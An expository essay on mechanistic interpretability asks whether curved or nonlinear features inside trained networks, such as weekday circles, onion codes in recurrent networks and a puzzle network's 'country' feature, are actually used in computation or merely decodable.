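# Whether a nonlinear feature can be a computational object inside a trained neural network

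## How a network stores and uses information

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit the data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, points out that engineers choose this procedure but not what the network learns from it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use the numbers inside a trained network to try to work out how it gets from an input to an output.

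Researchers keep finding geometric shapes inside neural networks. For example, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports that the days of the week and the months of the year lie in calendar order around circles inside two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Researchers still dispute whether a network computes with a shape like this or whether the shape is only a pattern that an observer can plot.

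### Activations and layers

At each stage of processing an input, a network holds a list of numbers called an activation. A list of *d* numbers gives the position of a point in *d*-dimensional space, so we can describe directions, distances and curves among activations.

A layer turns one activation into the next in two steps. First, a linear map computes each new number as a weighted sum of the old ones, usually plus a constant. Then a nonlinearity applies a fixed function to each number separately. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Without the nonlinearity, stacked layers could compute nothing more than a single layer could, because a sequence of linear maps is itself a linear map. For example, no weighted sum computes the absolute value of *x*, but a network can compute it if one unit produces ReLU(*x*), another produces ReLU(−*x*),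 and the next layer adds them.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself. Every component takes a linear projection of the stream as its input ("reads" it) and adds its own output back in ("writes" to it). Leaving aside a rescaling step, the stream after layer *n* is therefore just a sum:

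h(n) = h(0) + A(1) + M(1) + … + A(n) + M(n)

Here h(0) is the token's starting vector, A is what a layer's attention heads add, and M is what its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) adds. The open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, has 28 layers and a residual stream of 3,584 numbers per token. Each layer has 28 attention heads and 18,944 MLP neurons.

An attention head moves information from one token to another. It applies linear maps to each token's stream to compute three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key (multiply matching entries, then add) gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head averages the values using those weights, and an output matrix converts the average into a vector that the head adds to the receiving token's stream. A stored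 quantity can enter the query or the key and change which token the head draws on, or it can enter the value and be moved by the head. Elhage and colleagues stressed that choosing which token to draw on and determining what to move are separable operations.

The MLP works on one token at a time. In its standard form it computes

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where σ is the nonlinearity. Each row of W₁ belongs to one neuron and picks out a direction. The neuron measures how far the activation extends along that direction, applies σ, and adds its own fixed output vector to the stream in proportion to the result. (Llama and Qwen models use a gated variant, in which a neuron multiplies two such measurements, only one of which goes through the nonlinearity.) This detail matters a good deal later on. Whatever shape the activations trace, a single neuron only ever receives weighted sums of their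 coordinates, so if a network does compute with a curve, it has to do so by combining many straight-line measurements.

In a question such as "what is six months after August?", the information about "six" and "August" starts at those two words, but the answer has to appear after the last token, so the network has to move information as well as combine it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) traced how Llama-3.1-8B does this. The offset, "six", reaches the last token at about layer 15, and the MLP of layer 18 combines it with the month.

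### Features as directions

In the loose sense, a feature is a property of the input that the activations encode, such as whether the text is a question or mentions a dog. Barez and colleagues also require a feature to have a causal effect on the model's behaviour. The loose sense is more useful here because the stricter one would settle part of this report's question by definition.

The simplest theory of how networks store features is the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, each feature has a fixed direction in activation space, and the distance along that direction is the feature's strength. An activation is then a sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. The classic example comes from word embeddings, which give every word a single vector. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives "queen". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage,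 Hume and colleagues (2022) gave a reason to expect features to be stored linearly. Linear maps make up most of a network's computation, and a neuron can pick out a feature in a single step if it is stored along a direction. Retrieving information stored in a nonlinear form would take several layers, and their intuition was that this would generally be inefficient.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate the hypothesis into two claims. The first is that activations are sums of feature directions, and the second is that a weighted sum of the activation's entries can recover each feature. The direction that stores a feature can differ from the direction that recovers it. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (1, 1). A text with cat-strength 2 and happy-strength 3 gives the activation (5, 3). Measuring along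 cat's own direction gives 5 instead of 2, because "happy" adds 3 to the first entry. Measuring with (1, −1) gives the correct cat-strength of 2, and measuring with (0, 1) gives the correct happy-strength of 3.

Superposition is the idea that a space of *d* dimensions can hold many more than *d* features if their directions overlap a little. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, it kept more of them, in directions that were not perpendicular.

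An example with five features in two dimensions shows why it helps if features are rarely active. Suppose the features' directions are spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart, and one feature is active at strength 1. Measuring along the five directions gives 1 for the active feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Subtracting 0.31 and applying ReLU leaves only the active feature. If two features that are not neighbours are active, each measures 0.19, while the inactive feature between them measures 0.62, so the same steps would leave only the inactive feature. Garg and colleagues proved that if at most *k* of *m* features are active at once, a number of dimensions proportional to *k*² log *m* is enough to recover all *m* linearly to within a fixed error. For a fixed *k*, the number of storable features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

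If activations are sums of a few directions from a very long list, it should be possible to learn the list. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to do this. Its encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of strengths, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the corresponding directions in proportion to their strengths. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt activation and the total of the strengths. *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026), an essay by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives an example in which one SAE direction is active on words beginning with "Port" and another on tokens starting with "Mor". The method assumes that directions are the right units, so an SAE will describe a curve as a collection of directions whether or not the network treats it that way.

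### Seven weekdays on a circle

The day of the week does not fit on a line, but the seven days can go on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at angle 0 and each following day a seventh of a turn (about 51.4 degrees) further round. Each day then has two coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle.

| Day | Angle (degrees) | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
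| Tuesday | 51.4 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 102.9 | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 154.3 | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 205.7 | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | 257.1 | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 308.6 | 0.62 | −0.78 |

The first coordinate is the same for Tuesday and Sunday, and for Thursday and Friday. A coordinate along a tilted direction can have a different value for each of the seven days, but the values cannot follow calendar order. They rise and then fall around the circle, so days from one side are mixed in with days from the other. The two coordinates together identify each day and place Sunday next to Monday.

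In a real model, this circle lies in a flat two-dimensional subspace of a space with thousands of dimensions. Engels and colleagues therefore call such features linear in one sense and nonlinear in another. They keep the linear representation hypothesis's claim that activations are sums of features, and reject only its claim that every feature has a single dimension.

Real weekday circles come close to the ideal one. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days in Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged the model's activations for each day and fitted a smooth loop through the seven averages. The parts of the loop between the days therefore came from the fitting, and Gupta and colleagues found little sign that those parts represented anything in the model. For other quantities, the activations themselves fill in the curve. Goodfire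 trained a small network to predict the next image of a car rolling in a valley, and the activations for different positions of the car formed roughly a curve, with nearby positions next to each other.

### Probes and patching

Most of the evidence about what activations contain and what they do comes from two kinds of experiment. One uses a probe, a small model that a researcher trains to predict some property from activations. Probes are often linear, meaning that they just compute a weighted sum. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of networks that control robots, includes a probe that predicts with 91.3% accuracy whether the robot is touching its target. The activations evidently contain this information, but the result doesn't show whether the robot's later layers extract it. It also doesn't show what shape the stored values have, because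 a linear probe measures only a few directions and the activations may curve in any of the others.

In patching, a researcher takes an activation, or the part of it that lies in some subspace, from a run on one input and puts it into a run on another. Feucht and colleagues took the part that carries the month from "six months after October" and inserted it into "two months after April". If that subspace supplies the month, the model should answer December, two months after October. They measured interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that produce the predicted output. Swapping an eight-dimensional subspace just before the layer 18 MLP gave an accuracy close to 100%.

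This is much better evidence of use than a probe gives. But the swap replaces everything in the subspace at once, moving the activation from one naturally occurring point to another. It would work equally well if the later layers depended on a circle, a single direction, or twelve unrelated points.

### The question

Goodfire's essay makes the strongest claim for shapes, that "geometric structures are the data structures of neural networks". In an ordinary program, a stack is a stack because other parts of the program push items onto it and pop them off. If a circle of weekdays is a data structure in the same way, later parts of the network must operate on it, and the result must depend on its being a circle.

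Finding a circle in a network's representations does not establish that the network uses it. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) found circles of months in simple word embeddings. These embeddings are learned only from how often words occur near each other, and they have no later layers that could use a circle. How often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, and the paper proves that this regularity alone is enough to produce the sine and cosine coordinates. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) found numbers lying on a curve in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but the model seemed to compare two numbers using a single direction.

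When activations trace a curve, do later components perform an operation on the curved quantity that depends on its shape? Or is the curve a by-product of the training data, while the operation depends on one direction within it or on something else?

If networks compute with their curves, mapping a curve is a step towards understanding the network's algorithm. If they mostly do not, we may learn more from an accurate map about the statistics of English than about how the model reaches its answers.

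It also determines which interventions to trust. In Goodfire's car example, moving an activation in a straight line between two positions produced garbled images and sometimes made the car jump to a third position, while moving it along the curve made the car roll smoothly over the hill. For Qwen's comparisons, patching one direction was often enough to change the answer. Someone who wants to alter a model's behaviour needs to know which case applies, and a successful trial may not show this. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, discusses a model that refuses harmful requests. A probe can show that refusal is decodable from a layer, and an intervention can show that changing the layer changes refusal on the prompts tested. Neither result establishes the mechanism of refusal or shows that the intervention will work against an untested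 jailbreak (a prompt written to get round the refusal).

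## What "nonlinear feature" can mean

Researchers call a feature nonlinear for several reasons, and an argument about one kind may not apply to another. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some of them that way. Its counterexamples to the strong version include the weekday circle and a recurrent network that stores the items of a sequence at different magnitudes. Yet a linear probe can pick out Monday on the circle, while it can recover almost nothing from the recurrent network.

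### Several dimensions in a flat subspace

The weekday circle needs two coordinates, but so do any two unrelated features. Engels and colleagues therefore needed a way to tell one two-dimensional feature from a pair of one-dimensional ones. They define a feature as a function that assigns a list of *d* numbers to each input in some set. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates lets us split them into two groups, *a* and *b*, that meet at least one of these conditions:

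- The groups are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). Engels and colleagues suggest the latitude and longitude of places as a possible example.
- The feature is a mixture. Its values fall into two sets that do not overlap, and one of the sets has fewer dimensions because *b* is always zero there. Breeds of dog would be an example if each breed had its own coordinate and only one coordinate was non-zero at a time.

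If no rotation and shift meets either condition, the feature is irreducible.

The two coordinates of the weekday circle depend on each other no matter how we rotate the circle. In the table of weekday coordinates above, if the first coordinate is 0.62, the second must be 0.78 or −0.78. The mixture condition is more awkward because, taken literally, it makes any seven separate points reducible. A line through two of the points is a lower-dimensional set that leaves out the others.

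In practice, Engels and colleagues use two graded scores. The first is the mutual information between the coordinates (how many bits of information one provides about the other), measured at the rotation where it is smallest. For GPT-2's weekdays, it was 0.95 bits. The second is the largest share of points that fit inside a thin band around a single line. This was 47.5% for the weekdays, whereas it would be two sevenths, or 29%, for seven equally common days on a perfect circle. On both scores, the weekdays were among the most irreducible of the groups of SAE directions tested.

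Irreducibility is defined by how the values are distributed in the data, without reference to later layers. Suppose the only towns in a model's data were on the shore of a round lake. Their latitudes and longitudes would form an irreducible ring, even if the model always used the two numbers separately.

The first version of the paper had the title *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. It set off a discussion about what "linear" should mean, and the published title has "One-Dimensionally Linear" instead. Chris Olah's contribution, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), was to admit that his team's own earlier definition had run together two claims: that features are one-dimensional, and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He proposed to keep the word "linear" for the second claim, which has two requirements:

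- **Composition as addition.** When several features are present, their contributions add up.
- **Intensity as scaling.** A stronger instance of a feature contributes a longer vector in the same direction.

A circle can meet both requirements. If a weekday contributes *r*(cos θ, sin θ) to the activation, then the angle θ gives the day and the radius *r* gives the strength, so each day has its own ray from zero. The GPT-2 data look roughly like this. Engels and colleagues found an "intensity" direction alongside the circle, which appears in their plots as the circle's radius, and they describe the overall shape as a cone.

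Olah thought that addition and scaling mattered much more than a feature's number of dimensions. A weight matrix *W* acts on each part of a sum separately, since W(x + y) = Wx + Wy. Researchers can therefore study its effect on one feature at a time, whether that feature has one dimension or two. If features did not add and scale, he wrote, "it's back to the drawing board". The weekday circle is a linear feature by his definition, and finding thousands more like it would not undermine the usual methods much.

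### A value stored along a curve

"Nonlinear" can also describe the path that activations follow as a quantity changes. In GPT-2, the activations for years of the twentieth century lie along a curve, and so do the activations for the number of characters in a line of text in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The relation between the value and the activation is nonlinear because equal steps in the value do not move the activation by equal steps in a fixed direction.

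A linear probe may still read the value very well. If a network stores *v* at the point (*v*, *v*²), the activations trace a parabola, but the first coordinate is exactly *v*. If the values are instead evenly spaced along a half-circle, no weighted sum of the two coordinates equals *v* exactly, but the best one accounts for 98.6% of its variance (96/π⁴). A researcher who saw only that score would probably conclude that the quantity lay on a straight line.

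A linear probe's score falls if the curve closes into a loop. When the days of the week are numbered 1 to 7 around a circle, the best linear probe for the number accounts for only 66% of the variance, because days 7 and 1 are neighbours. A linear probe can still identify a single day. Monday's first coordinate is 1.00 and no other day's is above 0.62, so a threshold of 0.8 on that coordinate picks out Monday. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) draws this distinction between a concept such as "day of the week", which may not fit on one line, and an instance such as Monday, which a linear probe can separate from the rest.

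A successful linear probe also doesn't show that the network gives a property its own direction. An essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series on interpretability, considers a code with features for combinations of colour and shape, such as "red square" and "red circle". A linear probe can predict "red" by adding up the red combinations, but the essay argues that we should not say this code has a "red" feature.

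### Features that no linear probe can read

In a stricter sense, a feature is nonlinear if the activations contain the information but no weighted sum of them recovers it. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found the clearest case in a network not designed to have one. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), which process tokens one at a time and update a single state vector at each step. Each network received up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then had to repeat them in order, so its state had to hold the whole sequence when the input ended. Networks with states of 48 to 1,024 numbers all learned the task, and even the smallest repeated 95% of sequences without a mistake.

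Csordás and colleagues expected each position in the sequence to have its own subspace, and in the larger networks it did. Replacing the subspaces for some positions with those from another sequence produced the predicted output in 91% of trials with 512 numbers and in 100% with 1,024. With 64 numbers, the same swap never worked, and using subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens raised the success rate to only 1%.

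The small networks used a different code. Each token added a vector to the state that pointed in the same direction wherever the token appeared, and the token's position determined the vector's length. Csordás and colleagues call this an "onion" representation, because each token is a layer that the network has to peel off to reach the next. To replace one token with another, they learned a vector for every token and a scale for every position, then added the scaled difference between the two tokens' vectors to the state. This produced the right new sequence 87% of the time when the state had 64 numbers. When they fixed the main parameters of the scaling rule instead of learning them, the replacement worked only 21% of the time.

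Csordás and colleagues also built a toy model in which each token's contribution is 0.4 times the size of the one before. It is easiest to follow with just two symbols, A stored as +1 and B as −1. The sequence A, B, B gives

1 − 0.4 − 0.16 = 0.44

The result is positive, so the first token is A. Subtracting A's contribution of 1 leaves −0.56, which is negative, so the second token is B. Subtracting B's contribution of −0.4 leaves −0.16, so the third token is also B. The method works because each contribution is larger in magnitude than all the later ones combined.

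No threshold on the original number gives the second token, because the second token alternates between B and A as the number increases. The four possible two-token sequences, BB, BA, AB and AA, have the values −1.4, −0.6, 0.6 and 1.4.

The real GRUs can peel off layers because each token they produce while repeating the sequence becomes their next input. On the 64-dimensional states, a linear probe that tried to decode the whole sequence at once got 1% of sequences right, and an ordinary MLP probe that did the same got 4%. A probe that removed one token at a time got 97%.

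Garg and colleagues divide the linear representation hypothesis into linear representation and linear accessibility, and this code satisfies only the first. The toy model's state is a sum of vectors, one for each token at each position, so the tokens are represented linearly. They are not linearly accessible, because a weighted sum cannot recover them all. The code also fails Olah's scaling requirement, because shrinking a token's vector to 0.4 times its size moves the token to the next position, when it should represent the same token more weakly.

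The network probably uses such a code because space is limited. Nine positions and 30 tokens make 270 combinations, and a separate direction for each would be a lot to fit into 64 dimensions, whereas the onion needs only 30 directions and a range of sizes. Garg and colleagues' theorems also support this explanation. With at most *k* of *m* features active, nonlinear decoding needs only about *k* log(*m*/*k*) dimensions, whereas for linear decoding the factor *k* becomes nearly *k*².

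It is less clear how much this matters for language models. Csordás and colleagues suspect that similar codes could arise in language models, which have to fit a huge number of features into the residual stream, but they tested only GRUs. They also point out that an onion representation is useful only for retrieving items in order or in reverse. To retrieve only the fifth item, a transformer would have to peel off the first four.

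### Any function of the activations

The MLP probe was nonlinear and still failed, so "a nonlinear probe can read it" means little until we know which probe. If we counted a property as a nonlinear feature whenever any function could compute it from the activations, every property of the input would qualify. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) shows that different prompts lead to different hidden states. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) summarises the proof, which concerns the final hidden state at the last token of a standard transformer language model and holds with probability one when the starting weights are random. Since that state determines the whole prompt, some function of it gives any fact about the prompt, even one that nobody would want to say the model has a feature for, such as whether the prompt's number of letters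 is prime.

Restricting the probe's size helps, but a small nonlinear probe can still learn an answer that the network never computed. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), an MLP probe on a task about the colours of objects had the right answer among its top ten guesses 82% to 88% of the time across six language models. It scored 88% to 99% with control labels, which test how much a probe can learn by itself, so its accuracy on the real labels is not good evidence that the models held the colour in a nonlinear form.

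### Two features on one axis

A small network from 2026 shows how much the verdict can depend on which feature we ask about. BlueDot, an organisation that teaches AI safety, released it for a contest called *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*. The network predicts eight yes-or-no properties of a short text, such as whether it mentions a food or asks a question. At one layer, seven of these properties each have a direction. Contestants had to identify the eighth property and explain how the network stores it.

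The eighth property is whether the text mentions a country. One contestant trained linear and MLP probes on the layer's 64 numbers and measured their AUC, the probability that a probe scores a text with the property higher than a text without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Both probes scored above 0.99 on the other seven properties, but on "country" the linear probe scored 0.487 and the MLP probe 0.987.

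The missing feature, "country", shares an axis with "food". Let *p* be an activation's position along the food direction, measured from a central point. The sign of *p* indicates whether the text mentions a food, and its absolute value is small when the text mentions a country. *p*² alone predicts "country" with an AUC of 0.976. The two properties are independent in the data, so a tendency for foods and countries to appear together does not explain this result.

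In an idealised version, *p* takes just four values. The variable *s* is 1 if the text mentions a food and −1 if it does not, and *c* is defined the same way for a country.

| Food (*s*) | Country (*c*) | *p* | Size of *p* | Product *sc* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −2 | 2 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | +2 | 2 | −1 |

Texts that mention a country are at −1 and 1, and texts that don't are at −2 and 2. A linear probe scores each text that mentions a country higher than half of the texts that don't and lower than the other half, so its AUC is exactly 0.5.

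The next layer can recover "country" with the pair of ReLU units that computes an absolute value, since ReLU(*p*) + ReLU(−*p*) = |*p*|. The sum is 1 for texts that mention a country and 2 for the rest, so a linear probe at the next layer can separate the two groups. The real network behaves much like this. Another contestant's linear probes for "country" were 99% accurate one layer before the puzzle layer, 43% accurate at the puzzle layer and 96% accurate one layer after it.

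A third contestant got a slightly better description by using a plane instead of a single axis. Texts that mention a country lie near the centre of the plane, and the angle depends on food and on whether the text is positive or negative in tone. In the next layer, neurons facing outwards in different directions together approximate the distance from the centre. The contestant also tested whether the network used that distance. Moving activations inwards changed the network's answer to "country" in 82% of cases where it had been "no country", and moving them outwards changed "country" to "no country" in 99%. The other seven answers hardly changed.

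So the network certainly uses this feature, and no linear probe can find it. It seems an ideal example of a nonlinear code. But the four values of *p* also satisfy

p = 1.5s − 0.5sc

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of *s* and the product *sc*, which is +1 when the text mentions both a food and a country, or neither. The network stores the features linearly, by addition along one axis, if we take them to be "food" and "both or neither", but not if we take them to be "food" and "country". Mentioning a country lowers *p* from 2 to 1 in a text that mentions a food but raises it from −2 to −1 in any other text, so "country" doesn't add a fixed amount to *p*.

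A linear probe would not recover "both or neither" perfectly either, because the product runs +1, −1, +1, −1 from *p* = −2 to *p* = 2, the same pattern as the second token in the onion. This is another feature that the activation represents linearly but does not make linearly accessible.

BlueDot designed its network to be a puzzle, so it shows that such a code is possible but not how often ordinary training produces one. Lee and colleagues describe the same dependence on the choice of variable in a network that was not built as a puzzle, a GPT model that other researchers trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a disc was black or white reached only 62% to 75% accuracy, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. The black-or-white label is again a product of two signs, one for whether the disc belongs to the player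 about to move and one for whether that player is black. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation is well defined only once it specifies the model, layer, feature and data.

The choice of variable is still not arbitrary, because in both cases what the later layers compute gives a reason to prefer one. The rules of Othello treat the two colours alike, so a network that predicts legal moves has to represent which discs belong to the player about to move, but does not need their colour. The puzzle network has an output for "country" and none for "both or neither", so its later layers have to turn the size of *p* into an answer about countries.

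## Present in the activations, used by the network, computed with

Suppose a researcher finds the days of the week on a circle at some layer of a language model. They could go on to make any of four claims about it, each stronger than the one before:

1. A probe can decode the day from the activations.
2. Changing the day in the activations changes the output to match.
3. The arrangement matters to that effect. Which days are neighbours, and how far apart they lie, makes a difference to what the later layers do.
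4. An identified operation takes the position on the circle as its input and returns another quantity.

A model could pass a patching test without computing with the circle. Suppose its later layers contain seven detectors, one for each day, and each detector triggers a stored answer. Replacing Monday's point with Thursday's would change the answer as predicted, but only because the seven points are far enough apart for the detectors to distinguish them. The network would work just as well if Tuesday and Friday traded places on the circle, provided their detectors were swapped too.

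Now suppose the later layers add three days by rotating the circle through three sevenths of a turn. They multiply Tuesday's coordinates, (0.62, 0.78), by a two-by-two matrix to get (−0.90, −0.43), which is Friday. The same matrix works for every day, including Saturday, because the days are evenly spaced and in calendar order. In this network the circle is a computational object in the full sense, because the computation depends on how the days are arranged on it. If Tuesday and Friday traded places, the rotation would give wrong answers.

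The third claim is an intermediate one. If moving an activation slightly round the circle always shifted the answer by a matching amount, we would have good reason to think the arrangement mattered, even if nobody knew which operation was responsible. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) argues for the full claim for a language model's character count. The number curve that Hindupur and colleagues found in Qwen seems not to satisfy even the third claim when the model compares numbers.

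A plot of the activations cannot show whether their arrangement matters, because the shape can change while the network's function stays the same. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, worked out how this happens in networks with one hidden layer. The simplest way is to add a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero. For example, if a layer stores a quantity *v* in one neuron, so that the activations lie on a straight line, adding such a neuron to compute ReLU(*v* − 1) bends the line at *v* = 1 without changing any output.

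Theiss and colleagues also compared small networks by how similar their activations were for each pair of inputs. These patterns of similarity could be nearly uncorrelated between networks that computed exactly the same function, and highly correlated between networks that computed different functions. Shapes are somewhat more informative in the version of a network with the smallest weights. Under certain conditions, that version has a unique geometry in which each feature's size reflects its contribution to the function, but ordinary training isn't guaranteed to produce it.

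### Harding's conditions for representation

Philosophers of cognitive science have long asked what it takes for an internal state to represent something. Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, drew three conditions from that literature and proposed an experiment for each:

- **Information.** The activations carry information about the property. The test is whether a probe can predict the property on inputs that were not in its training set.
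- **Use.** The network uses that information to perform its task. The test is to reduce the information, leave information about other properties alone, and see whether performance gets worse in the expected way.
- **Misrepresentation.** It must be possible for an activation to have the property wrong. The test is to take an input on which the network fails, correct the activation, and see whether the output improves.

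To test whether a network uses a feature, we have to check that intervening on the feature changes the output in the expected way. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children", and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If an intervention removes the information that the subject is singular, the two probabilities should move towards 50% each. If the model switches to "was" instead, the intervention has changed something other than the information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

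Harding illustrates misrepresentation with a hypothetical case in which the language model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One explanation is that BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activation so that probes label the word a noun should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

The requirement that a representation can be wrong helps explain some mistakes. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a review of how different fields use the word "representation", give the example of someone wearing prism glasses that flip what they see. Their visual system carries as much information about where things are as anyone else's, yet they reach to the wrong side. If representing meant only carrying information, we could not explain this by saying that the visual system has the location wrong. However,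 *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves the requirement out, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers it redundant for its purposes. Harding offers the three conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a definition.

Information corresponds to the claim that a probe can decode the property. Use and misrepresentation both support the claim that changing the property changes the output. Feucht and colleagues' patching experiment is close to a test for misrepresentation. After the swap, the model's activations had the wrong month for the prompt, and the model gave the answer that would have been right for that month.

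None of the three conditions requires the arrangement to matter, and the network with seven detectors satisfies all three. Baker and colleagues come closer to such a requirement when they distinguish whether information is in a "usable format" from whether the system uses it. They point out that usability is relative to a decoder, just as an encrypted file is useful only to someone with the key. But a network could use information that happens to be in a convenient format without depending on the details of that format, so their distinction doesn't settle whether the arrangement matters.

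Harding's test for use also needs a change before it can apply to nonlinear features. We don't know how the later layers decode a property, so she uses probes as stand-ins for them. An intervention has to reduce the information available to every plausible stand-in. One constraint she suggests is that plausible stand-ins are linear, though she treats this as a default that evidence can overturn. The BlueDot puzzle network overturns it, because no linear probe at the puzzle layer can decode "country". Under the constraint, we would conclude that the activations lack information that the network later uses.

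### Decodable without an effect

Several studies from 2026 tested whether a network uses information in the same place where a probe reads it best. Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, asked where Llama-3.3-70B represents its conversation partner's level of expertise. They generated 28 dialogues about planning research, in which the model played characters ranging from a high-school student to a professor. The characters never stated their credentials, so the model had to infer its partner's level from how they wrote. A linear probe was most accurate at layer 8 of 80, where it picked the correct level out of four 79% of the time. By layer 40, its accuracy was close to chance.

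They then took pairs of dialogues that differed in one participant's expertise and patched the difference in activations from one dialogue into the other. They measured the effect with a probe at the last layer they sampled, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the full difference came through. The effect was 0.01 for patches at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36, and above 0.90 from layer 40 onward. Late patches also changed about a third of the model's five most probable next words, while patches at layer 8 changed almost none.

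The late result is less informative than it looks, because we should expect the effect to grow with depth for almost any property. Adding the whole difference turns one activation into the other, so the patch carries everything that differs between the dialogues, and a late patch leaves few layers that could undo it. The result at layer 8 is more useful because it shows that the most readable copy of the information had almost no influence. The model may still use the partner's expertise, since later attention heads can access what the partner wrote earlier in the dialogue.

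*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a language model that chooses moves in a board game. It tested 100 pairs of boards with different best moves. After patching from one board to the other at layer 25 of 28, the model chose the other board's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 without a patch and 12 with a patch from an unrelated board. The same patch at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. Pushing the activations along a mid-layer direction that encodes the turn also left the output intact, although random directions of the same size disrupted it. This is fairly good evidence that the model does not compute its move from that direction.

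A probe can also mislead about which features matter within a single layer. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model, instructed to deceive, judged factual statements. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features. They ranked these features first by how closely each feature's direction lined up with the probe's weights, and then by how strongly a small change in the feature would move the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

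Removing features that ranked highly on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The probe-only features, however, shifted the probe's output by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features.

Part of this difference comes from the method, because Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features partly for their influence on the output. The alignment ranking also ignores how active a feature is, and removing an inactive feature changes nothing. When they selected features by both activity and alignment, removing them flipped 17.6% of answers. So the probe did help identify features that affect the model's answers, but its weights alone were a poor guide.

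Alternatively, the probe may have found something that merely accompanies the property. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) considers this possibility for a syntactic property that showed up more clearly in probe results than in the models' answers. Pushing activations along the probe's direction did not change behaviour at any strength tested, but replacing whole activations did at particular layers. Something in those activations therefore affected behaviour, but apparently not the direction the probe had learned.

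The clearest case comes from a task simple enough that researchers know what the network has to do. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets such as ([{}]). To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. It could track depth (how many brackets are open) or distances in the nesting, and probes partly recovered both. The probe's estimates of depth correlated with the true values at 0.67.

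Sharma and colleagues then removed the eight directions in the residual stream that best encoded distance. Accuracy on widely separated pairs of brackets fell by 1.5 percentage points, while removing eight random directions lowered it by 48.5 points. Removing the depth information also had little effect. But when they blocked the attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket, accuracy on a harder set of tasks fell by 96.7 points. Blocking a random link lowered it by 1.4 points.

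Sharma and colleagues conclude from a further test that the second layer's attention head probably does use some of the decodable geometry, although the result above seems to prove that the network finds the matching bracket without using depth or distance. They removed the probe's directions from that layer's query and key vectors, which determine where the head attends. With eight dimensions removed, attention to the correct bracket fell by 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1.

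The likely explanation is that the probes were for the output of the final block. The head has already found the bracket by then, so removing information there comes too late to affect the search. However, no comparison with random directions is reported for the query and key test, and removing random directions from the residual stream did a lot of damage, so it is unclear how specifically the head depends on depth or distance. When removing information has no effect, we can conclude only that the network did not need it at that place.

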